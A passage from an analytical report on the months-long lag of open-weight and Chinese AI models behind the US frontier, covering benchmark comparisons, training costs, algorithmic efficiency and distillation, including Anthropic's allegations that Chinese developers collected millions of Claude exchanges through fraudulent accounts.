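Those two numbers for 2026 are hard to reconcile, because a frontier rising 14 points a year takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The mismatch may arise because an open model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, and the gap in points then widens with every new closed model until the next open release.

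The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also followed the gap. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, using other organisations' data, and noted that it had narrowed over two years. AISI then published results from its own tests of hacking ability in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

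AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest need at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one of the best closed models from five months earlier.

AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It used both kinds of test to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open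 models released between January and September 2025.

Later figures are at the upper end of that range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking in October 2026.

| Date | Source | Basis of the comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, since January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| December 2025 | AISI | Other organisations' data | 4 to 8 months |
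| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

### Chinese models against American ones

Some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American, though people often treat the two categories as the same. In July 2024 the strongest open model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which scored about the same as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. This helps explain why the average lag since 2023 is longer for Chinese models than for open ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, and every frontier model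 in that period was American.

Most estimates from the autumn of 2026 put the United States six to nine months ahead of China. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, put the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and quoted David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying it was six to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that the gap was six to seven months and would be about twice as long if Chinese developers could not follow American ones so closely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a lower estimate of three to six months from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, but warned that Chinese models could end up nine months behind.

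The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested some of the same models as AISI. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder, a news site, reported that CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

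Other reports describe a much smaller gap. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index, which said that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

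Percentages like these measure the gap between two scores, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. Kimi K3 scored about 3% less than Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, yet it was more than four months behind the American frontier. The percentages also come from different scales, which is why Bloomberg Intelligence could call 6% a record low in June after Stanford had reported 2.7% in March. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind, while commentators keep describing China as catching up.

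### Why the estimates disagree

Even with the same data, a lag in months depends on how it is defined. Models come out at intervals and rarely have identical scores, so there may be no exact match to count from. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists three alternatives: counting from the nearest frontier model below the follower, from the nearest one above it, or from the point where a smooth line through the frontier reaches the follower's score.

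Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, lagged the frontier by 4.4 to 5.3 months, depending on the method. It came out 161 days after GPT-5.3 Codex, the nearest frontier model below it in score, and 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, the nearest above. Epoch's trend line reached 157.3 about 156 days before Kimi K3 came out. scaling01 prefers to use the trend line.

The measured lag between open and closed models can depend more on the day of measurement than on the method. On 15 July 2026, the best open model was GLM-5.2, and a closed model had first reached its score nearly eight months earlier. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to 4.4 months. Measuring one day later could have changed the conclusion from open models falling behind to open models catching up.

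The choice of tests makes a similar difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts a model's lag from the first closed model to reach the same level. By this rule, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, and 6.9 months behind on Epoch's scores. A model can also be closer to the frontier in some skills than in others, as AISI found with short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks.

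### What public test scores leave out

All these estimates could understate the real lead. They start from the day a model becomes available for testing, so they leave out anything a company has built but not yet shown. Epoch's September list has no score for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, even though AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. AISI also warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate does not predict how soon open models will match those jumps.

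Followers may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use, because they can train on similar questions. Tests with a maximum score can hide a gap between two models that both score near the top, as R1 and o1 did on MATH.

Some errors make the lead look too large. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. It also ran them on other companies' servers, where shortcuts to save money can make a model perform worse than its developer's own version. The ECI frontier includes models such as GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute per answer than most customers will pay for, so a follower may be closer to the models that people use every day.

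The errors are hard to compare, but unreleased models are probably the largest source. They could add months to the lead, while AISI described its own underestimate as slight.

### A steady lag or a growing one

A steady lag could support the view that secrets don't last, because followers always arrive within months, or the view that the frontier keeps moving, because followers are always behind. A lag that grew from year to year would favour the second view, because it would suggest that each new method or larger training run was harder to match than the last.

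The lead has not clearly grown so far. Epoch's average gap for open models rose from three months to four, but that change is much smaller than the differences between methods. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, and Epoch's later estimate was 6–7. For Chinese models, the autumn estimates of around six and a half months are close to the average of seven since 2023.

When R1 came out, the best open model was 3 points below the frontier. The gap has since risen and fallen, peaking at 8.6 points after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and at 11.5 after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rising peaks fit what Gwern and Amodei expected, but in July a single open model, Kimi K3, cut the gap to 5.2.

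When progress speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months can become a larger gap in ability. Four months of progress added about 2 ECI points before reasoning models and adds nearly 5 now.

Amodei's forecast that the "crossover point" would soon pass has been less accurate. At least seven companies besides OpenAI (Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek) have since released models that scored higher than o3. He was right that spending would grow and that DeepSeek would fall back, but he may have underestimated how many companies could afford to follow.

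### Whether OpenAI itself stayed first

OpenAI held first place on the ECI for about 83% of the time between September 2024 and 1 September 2026. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google led for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that autumn. Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and still held it on 1 September.

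Individual models now lead for a much shorter time than they used to. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. After that, OpenAI stayed on top mainly by replacing its own models every few months rather than by protecting one breakthrough.

It is also uncertain who was first in the summer of 2026. On 1 September, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) scored within 1.5 points of one another, and Epoch's interval for each score was more than 5 points wide.

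## What it costs to follow and what it costs to lead

DeepSeek followed o1 quickly and, by its own account, cheaply. If following costs far less than leading, many companies can afford to follow, and a leader may struggle to recover its research costs. But the best-known figures cover only a small part of what leaders or followers spend.

### What DeepSeek said it spent

DeepSeek published its costs in two parts. The first, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), covers V3, the general model whose base version became the starting point for R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 that American developers used but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

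2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek published the second part eight months after R1's release, in material accompanying the Nature paper. It was the company's first estimate of R1's training cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
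| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Turning V3's base model into a reasoning model therefore cost about 5% as much as training V3.

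MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a similar cost. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU hours, and cost $0.53 million.

### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million for the final run excluded its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning chips while they are used for other work.

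That last omission may be very large. V3's training used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour would cost $876 million, roughly 150 times the published cost of V3 and R1 together. This comparison is crude because DeepSeek had several types of chips and probably used some to serve users. But a company with only $6 million could not have done what DeepSeek did.

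The $294,000 figure is even less complete. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. It leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips, and its breakdown has no entry for approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped, such as search.

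The two totals aren't fully separate either. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and the 5,000 hours of V3 post-training do not include the compute used to build that model.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions doubts about the reported GPU hours, but also cites DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The published numbers are plausible costs for the final runs, but comparing them with another company's whole research budget is misleading.

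### What OpenAI spent, and on what

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. Press reports put the cost of training models at $3 billion, running them for users at $1.8 billion, and "research compute" at $1 billion. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the real cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated the real cost at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion for research and development.

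Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the December preview of o3. It chose those dates to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. The runs cost about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

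GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million.

Epoch AI assumed that training o1, o3 and their smaller versions took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the GPT-4o models they were built on. DeepSeek's figure of 5% for R1 falls inside that range. If the assumption is right, the final training run for o1 may have been cheap for OpenAI too, and the expensive part may have been working out what to run.

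These estimates are rough. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI considered the totals plausible because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and was losing a lot of money.

### Which costs a follower can skip

A follower that knows which idea worked can skip most of the tests that the leader paid for, as in the earlier example of twenty plausible ideas. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that a follower can also train on text from the leader's models or study how those models behave.

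If followers save on experiments in these ways, final runs should take up a larger share of their research spending than of a leader's. Denain and Wu could test this because MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, approximate cost |
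|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its video generator, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%, although that is too low because the total still includes research on video. Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question.

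The absolute amounts are more informative than the shares. Z.ai spent about $190 million on computing other than final training runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Z.ai still ran experiments, but with about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's spending. Part of the difference must reflect a lower target, because Z.ai's models were weaker than OpenAI's. The rest is consistent with a follower paying for fewer failed experiments.

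### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Followers also save by waiting, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and assemble better data. Estimates of the rate vary enormously.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into a single measure of capability, an early version of the index that Epoch AI now publishes. They related it to training compute with this equation:

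C = k · ln(F) + b

*C* is a model's capability, *F* is the compute used to train it, *k* measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at about 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

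The result is very sensitive to *k*. The three generations of Llama gave central estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their figure of 6 is not quite the rate at which a follower's costs fall.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures that rate more directly. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of thirteen performance levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the team identified the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 per year, and by a weighted average of nearly 60. Individual results ranged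 from about 2 to about 30,000. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that such scattered results were a sign of an unreliable method. He suspected that they came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient training with a lot of compute. When the author removed both models, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about how much the two mattered. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. But he agreed that the cost of catching up falls much faster than the threefold a year that earlier work had found for pretraining.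 His own forecast implied that it would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

Shah's distinction between catching up with an efficient leader and catching up with a wasteful one helps explain DeepSeek's reputation. Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times V3's total, although V3 was at least as good. V3 came out five months later, and at that pace the compute needed to train an equally good model would fall 300-fold in a year. Part of the saving came from DeepSeek's real progress, and part probably came from Meta having used more compute than it needed.

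Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed estimates like these and settled on about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author considered this a rough guess and thought much of the progress came from better data, which a follower has to collect, buy or generate for itself.

### The price of staying six months behind

If the required compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by a factor of √*r* in six months. The six-month reduction is therefore about 2.4-fold when *r* is 6, 4-fold when *r* is 16 and 7.7-fold when *r* is 60. The table applies these rates to a training run that costs the leader $100 million, assuming constant chip prices.

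| Fall in compute needed per year | Cost after 130 days | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 1 year | Compute needed to stay 6 months behind, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | $53 million | $41 million | $17 million | 18% |
| 16 times | $37 million | $25 million | $6 million | 11% |
| 60 times | $23 million | $13 million | $2 million | 6% |

The last column accounts for growth in the leader's compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about five times a year, so the leader's newest run uses about 2.2 times as much compute as its run of six months ago. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a follower can match the leader's six-month-old model with 1/2.4 of the compute that model took, which is 18% of the compute in the leader's newest run.

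A developer willing to stay six months behind the leader can manage with a small fraction of the leader's compute. But to keep the same distance, it must increase its compute fivefold each year, as the leader does. A fixed budget soon stops being enough, however fast algorithms improve.

### Cheap following and the leader's income

A leader has to recover the cost of its experiments as well as its final training run, and it can charge the most while nobody else sells anything as good. OpenAI would have needed to earn about $38 million a day to recover $5 billion of research spending in the 130 days between o1-preview and R1, but its 2024 revenue averaged about $10 million a day. This example exaggerates the problem, since a year of research serves several models and some customers stay when a cheaper rival appears. Still, a follower that spent a fraction as much can set a price that the leader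 can match only by giving up most of its return. If investors see this happen repeatedly, they may stop funding the research needed for the next lead.

Drawing on his time at OpenAI, Miles Brundage wrote in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that other companies usually matched each advance within months, and that latecomers spent much less because they could use published techniques. He concluded that no secret would let the United States keep a monopoly on AI that exceeds human abilities. He thought China might come second and still gain very powerful military and economic capabilities.

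Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that with such small leads, a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage unless it keeps improving its models or offers something else, such as better integration with other products.

By this argument, a leader can't rest on one discovery, but followers don't necessarily end up ahead. If cheap copies made research unprofitable and the leader stopped doing it, followers would have to pay for experiments themselves. Followers also need chips to serve their customers. Brundage suspected that a lack of chips was why DeepSeek struggled to run its app when millions of people started using it, since reasoning models need a lot of compute for every answer.

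### The same savings in the leader's hands

Brundage also observed that the savings from new techniques eventually went back to the companies with the most compute, which used them in their next training runs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already built a model around this point. They wrote performance as a function of the money invested:

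p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the investment in dollars, *f_h* converts dollars into compute, and *f_a* converts compute into performance. Cheaper chips improve *f_h* and better algorithms improve *f_a*. Either improvement reduces the investment needed for a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance that a given investment can buy, which they call the performance effect.

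Suppose a valuable ability appears only above a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the largest spender crosses that level first and has the ability to itself for a while. A medium-sized company crosses it next, and eventually a single researcher can. By then the largest spender has moved on to abilities that nobody else has, so it keeps its lead.

Based on estimates from Ho and colleagues, better algorithms and data alone would raise the capability of a developer with constant compute by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year because the leaders also use more compute. A developer that adopted every new technique but never bought more chips would therefore fall behind by about 0.25 units a year, or five to six months of frontier progress.

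Some techniques may also be more useful to developers with more compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. If reasoning methods behave the same way, a leader gains more from a published recipe than a small follower does. The experiment used far less compute than any commercial model, so applying the result to the frontier is speculative.

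The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which were more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s and had little left to gain. Near such a ceiling, extra compute improves performance less and less. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a language model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Improving accuracy from 98% to 99% is hardly worth that much compute for short answers that a person checks anyway, but it raises the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake from 13% to 37%.

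Pilz and colleagues also point to contests in which only relative performance counts, such as financial trading or lawsuits, so a slightly better model can win most of the rewards. War is somewhat similar, so a small lead that is worth little in the market could matter more to a government.

In the basic model, every developer gets each improvement at the same time. Dropping this assumption helps the leader, because frontier companies had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023 and others could learn them only through leaks or independent discovery. But most of the leader's advantage in the model comes from its larger budget and would remain even if it had no secrets.

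### What spending in 2026 adds

The leaders' budgets grew after R1, which suggests that cheap following did not destroy the incentive to lead. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025 and more than seven times its total for 2024. More than a year after DeepSeek showed how cheaply a rival could follow, investors evidently still expected leading to be profitable. They could be wrong, since a spending commitment doesn't guarantee a profit, and in 2024 OpenAI spent nearly twice as much on compute as it earned.

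Larger budgets also raise the cost of following. Suppose half of the $50 billion goes to research and development, and a tenth of that, $2.5 billion, goes to final training runs. Both fractions are guesses based loosely on 2024. Staying six months behind would then cost about $460 million in final runs if the required compute falls by a factor of 6 each year, and about $140 million if it falls by a factor of 60. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its computing for research and development in the year to September 2025.

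Yet open models from Chinese companies were still only about four to seven months behind in 2026. Their developers may have found much more money for compute, or costs may be falling at the faster rates. They may also have saved money by training on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this on a large scale, and the estimate of 6 times a year excludes models built that way.

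Developers can also rent compute from each other. SpaceX has rented some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business. A company short of chips can close part of the gap by renting them, if the owner is willing and the owner's government allows the deal.

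## How much copying depends on public release

DeepSeek matched o1 after OpenAI had released it. Critics of the copying argument say a company could choose not to release its next advance. How much that would protect the company depends on what followers get from a release and whether they have ever caught up without one.

### What a release gives a rival

A release shows rivals that a capability is possible, and they can aim for its published scores. Anyone who can use the model can also collect its answers and train on them. Some developers also publish the model's weights or a paper on the method. OpenAI and DeepSeek differed greatly in how much they released.

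| What a rival gets | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Yes | Yes, and proof that a simple recipe is enough |
| A target | Scores on public tests | Scores on many of the same tests |
| Outputs to train on | Final answers and a summary of the reasoning | Final answers and the full reasoning |
| A paper on the method | No, only the general idea | Yes, though many details came eight months later |
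| Weights | No | Yes, with permission to distil from them |

o1 also gave rivals useful outputs, even though OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described one such use in November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

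Whether DeepSeek did something similar for R1 is disputed. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, quoted by TechInformed, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so its original training data could not have included o1's reasoning. After DeepSeek trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it did much better than GPT-4o on competition mathematics. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning without a reasoning model to imitate. It doesn't show what text went into V3, the much larger model on which DeepSeek built R1. Still, OpenAI's chief research officer said that DeepSeek had independently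 found some of o1's core ideas, so the proof that such a model was possible and the performance to aim for probably mattered more to R1 than o1's outputs did.

Those who followed R1 had much more to work with, and many started from DeepSeek's models instead of repeating its work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as R1 and scored 79.7% on the 2024 AIME against R1's 79.8%. But its developers began with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then added reinforcement learning. American companies also benefit from open weights. Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

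### How distillation works

The developer of the new model, called the student, first writes or collects a large number of questions. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It usually discards replies that are wrong or badly written. Then it trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, by making this quantity as small as possible:

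loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here *x* is the question, *y_t* is token number *t* of the teacher's reply, *T* is the number of tokens in the reply, and *p* is the probability the student gives that token, based on the question and the earlier tokens. A token that the student gives a probability of 10% adds about 2.3 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 80%, the token adds about 0.2.

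This is ordinary language model training on unusually good text. A student model trained on a correct solution learns something from every token, even on problems it could never have solved alone, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning learns nothing from a problem if all sixteen of its attempts fail.

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while the model distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. Hindustan Times reports that a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 samples from the company's most powerful model.

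Distillation has become more valuable as reinforcement learning has come to take more compute, because it lets followers skip part of that training. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

A developer can also use the teacher model to grade answers or write problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tasks in which DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other companies may have used Claude to write new training problems. DeepSeek's researchers had named hard questions and a reliable way to check the answers as two of the three keys to R1, and a good enough teacher can supply some of both.

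A developer that distills a leader's model gets a model that reasons better, but still doesn't know how the leader trained the original or how to train something stronger. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, gave this as a reason to avoid distillation when he spoke to his staff in July 2026. According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, he said distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the frontier, but that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the frontier that way. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers had also warned that heavy reliance on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

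### The collection that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

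The numbers were far higher by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives separate counts for five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
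| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic said that Alibaba had collected written-out reasoning in particular and used it in training three versions of its Qwen models.

Not every exchange became training data, though. Anthropic said that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers believed Claude's answers came from Moonshot's model, and Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training.

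All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and favours tighter controls on chip exports to China. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the American think tank SCSP, is sympathetic to Anthropic's concerns but treats the company's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

According to the February report, Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its requests to the new model. DeepSeek took 130 days to respond to o1 with a comparable model, but a company that already has a collection system can start learning from a new model within a day.

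Some of the companies also used Claude as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to develop environments for reinforcement learning and to study new model designs. Whitfill expected this when he argued that a follower could use the leader's model to design its next model.

### How the companies and Beijing answered

The accused companies have said little in public about the September counts. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. ByteDance took a different course from its rivals by giving up distillation. Zhang accepted that this was making the company fall behind, but ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while.

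Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials say in its defence. Anthropic calls it legitimate when a developer distils its own models, as most large developers do to make cheaper versions for customers. The objection is to collecting another company's outputs by deception and against its terms. An American official told Reuters that when US Commerce Department officials raised this at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

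In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy that supports distillation as a way to make small, cheap models for factories, though The Straits Times found no government instruction to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

The dispute over distillation has become part of the wider contest over technology. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against firms whose distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft". Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned in September of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

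### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times, which reported his estimate, put the present gap at three to six months, so Khan's estimate implies a gap of roughly six months to a year. ChinaTalk also estimated that the gap would roughly double if Chinese developers couldn't follow so closely, but it started from a longer current gap. Both estimates are judgements, because nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without distillation.

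An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Anthropic made a weaker claim than the official, writing that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

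The gap in compute spending gives some reason to believe that followers are getting outside help. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. We would expect a company with so little compute to fall well behind if it had to discover everything by experiment. But distillation is only one way to avoid those experiments.

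The same problem weakens a claim from the lobbying side, in the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, that a steady lag of a few months fits a repeated cycle of distillation and release better than it fits independent innovation. A steady lag fits other explanations just as well. In Gan's equation, for example, a follower that learns from the leader by any route tends to settle at a fairly constant distance behind. The lag also predates the campaigns Anthropic described, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

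R1 counts against the view that distillation explains nearly all of the catching up. SCSP's chart of Epoch's scores shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 came out. That was the smallest gap on the chart, even though OpenAI had hidden the reasoning of the model that R1 was following. SCSP acknowledged that Chinese engineers had made real gains, and that test scores can't separate those gains from the benefits of distillation.

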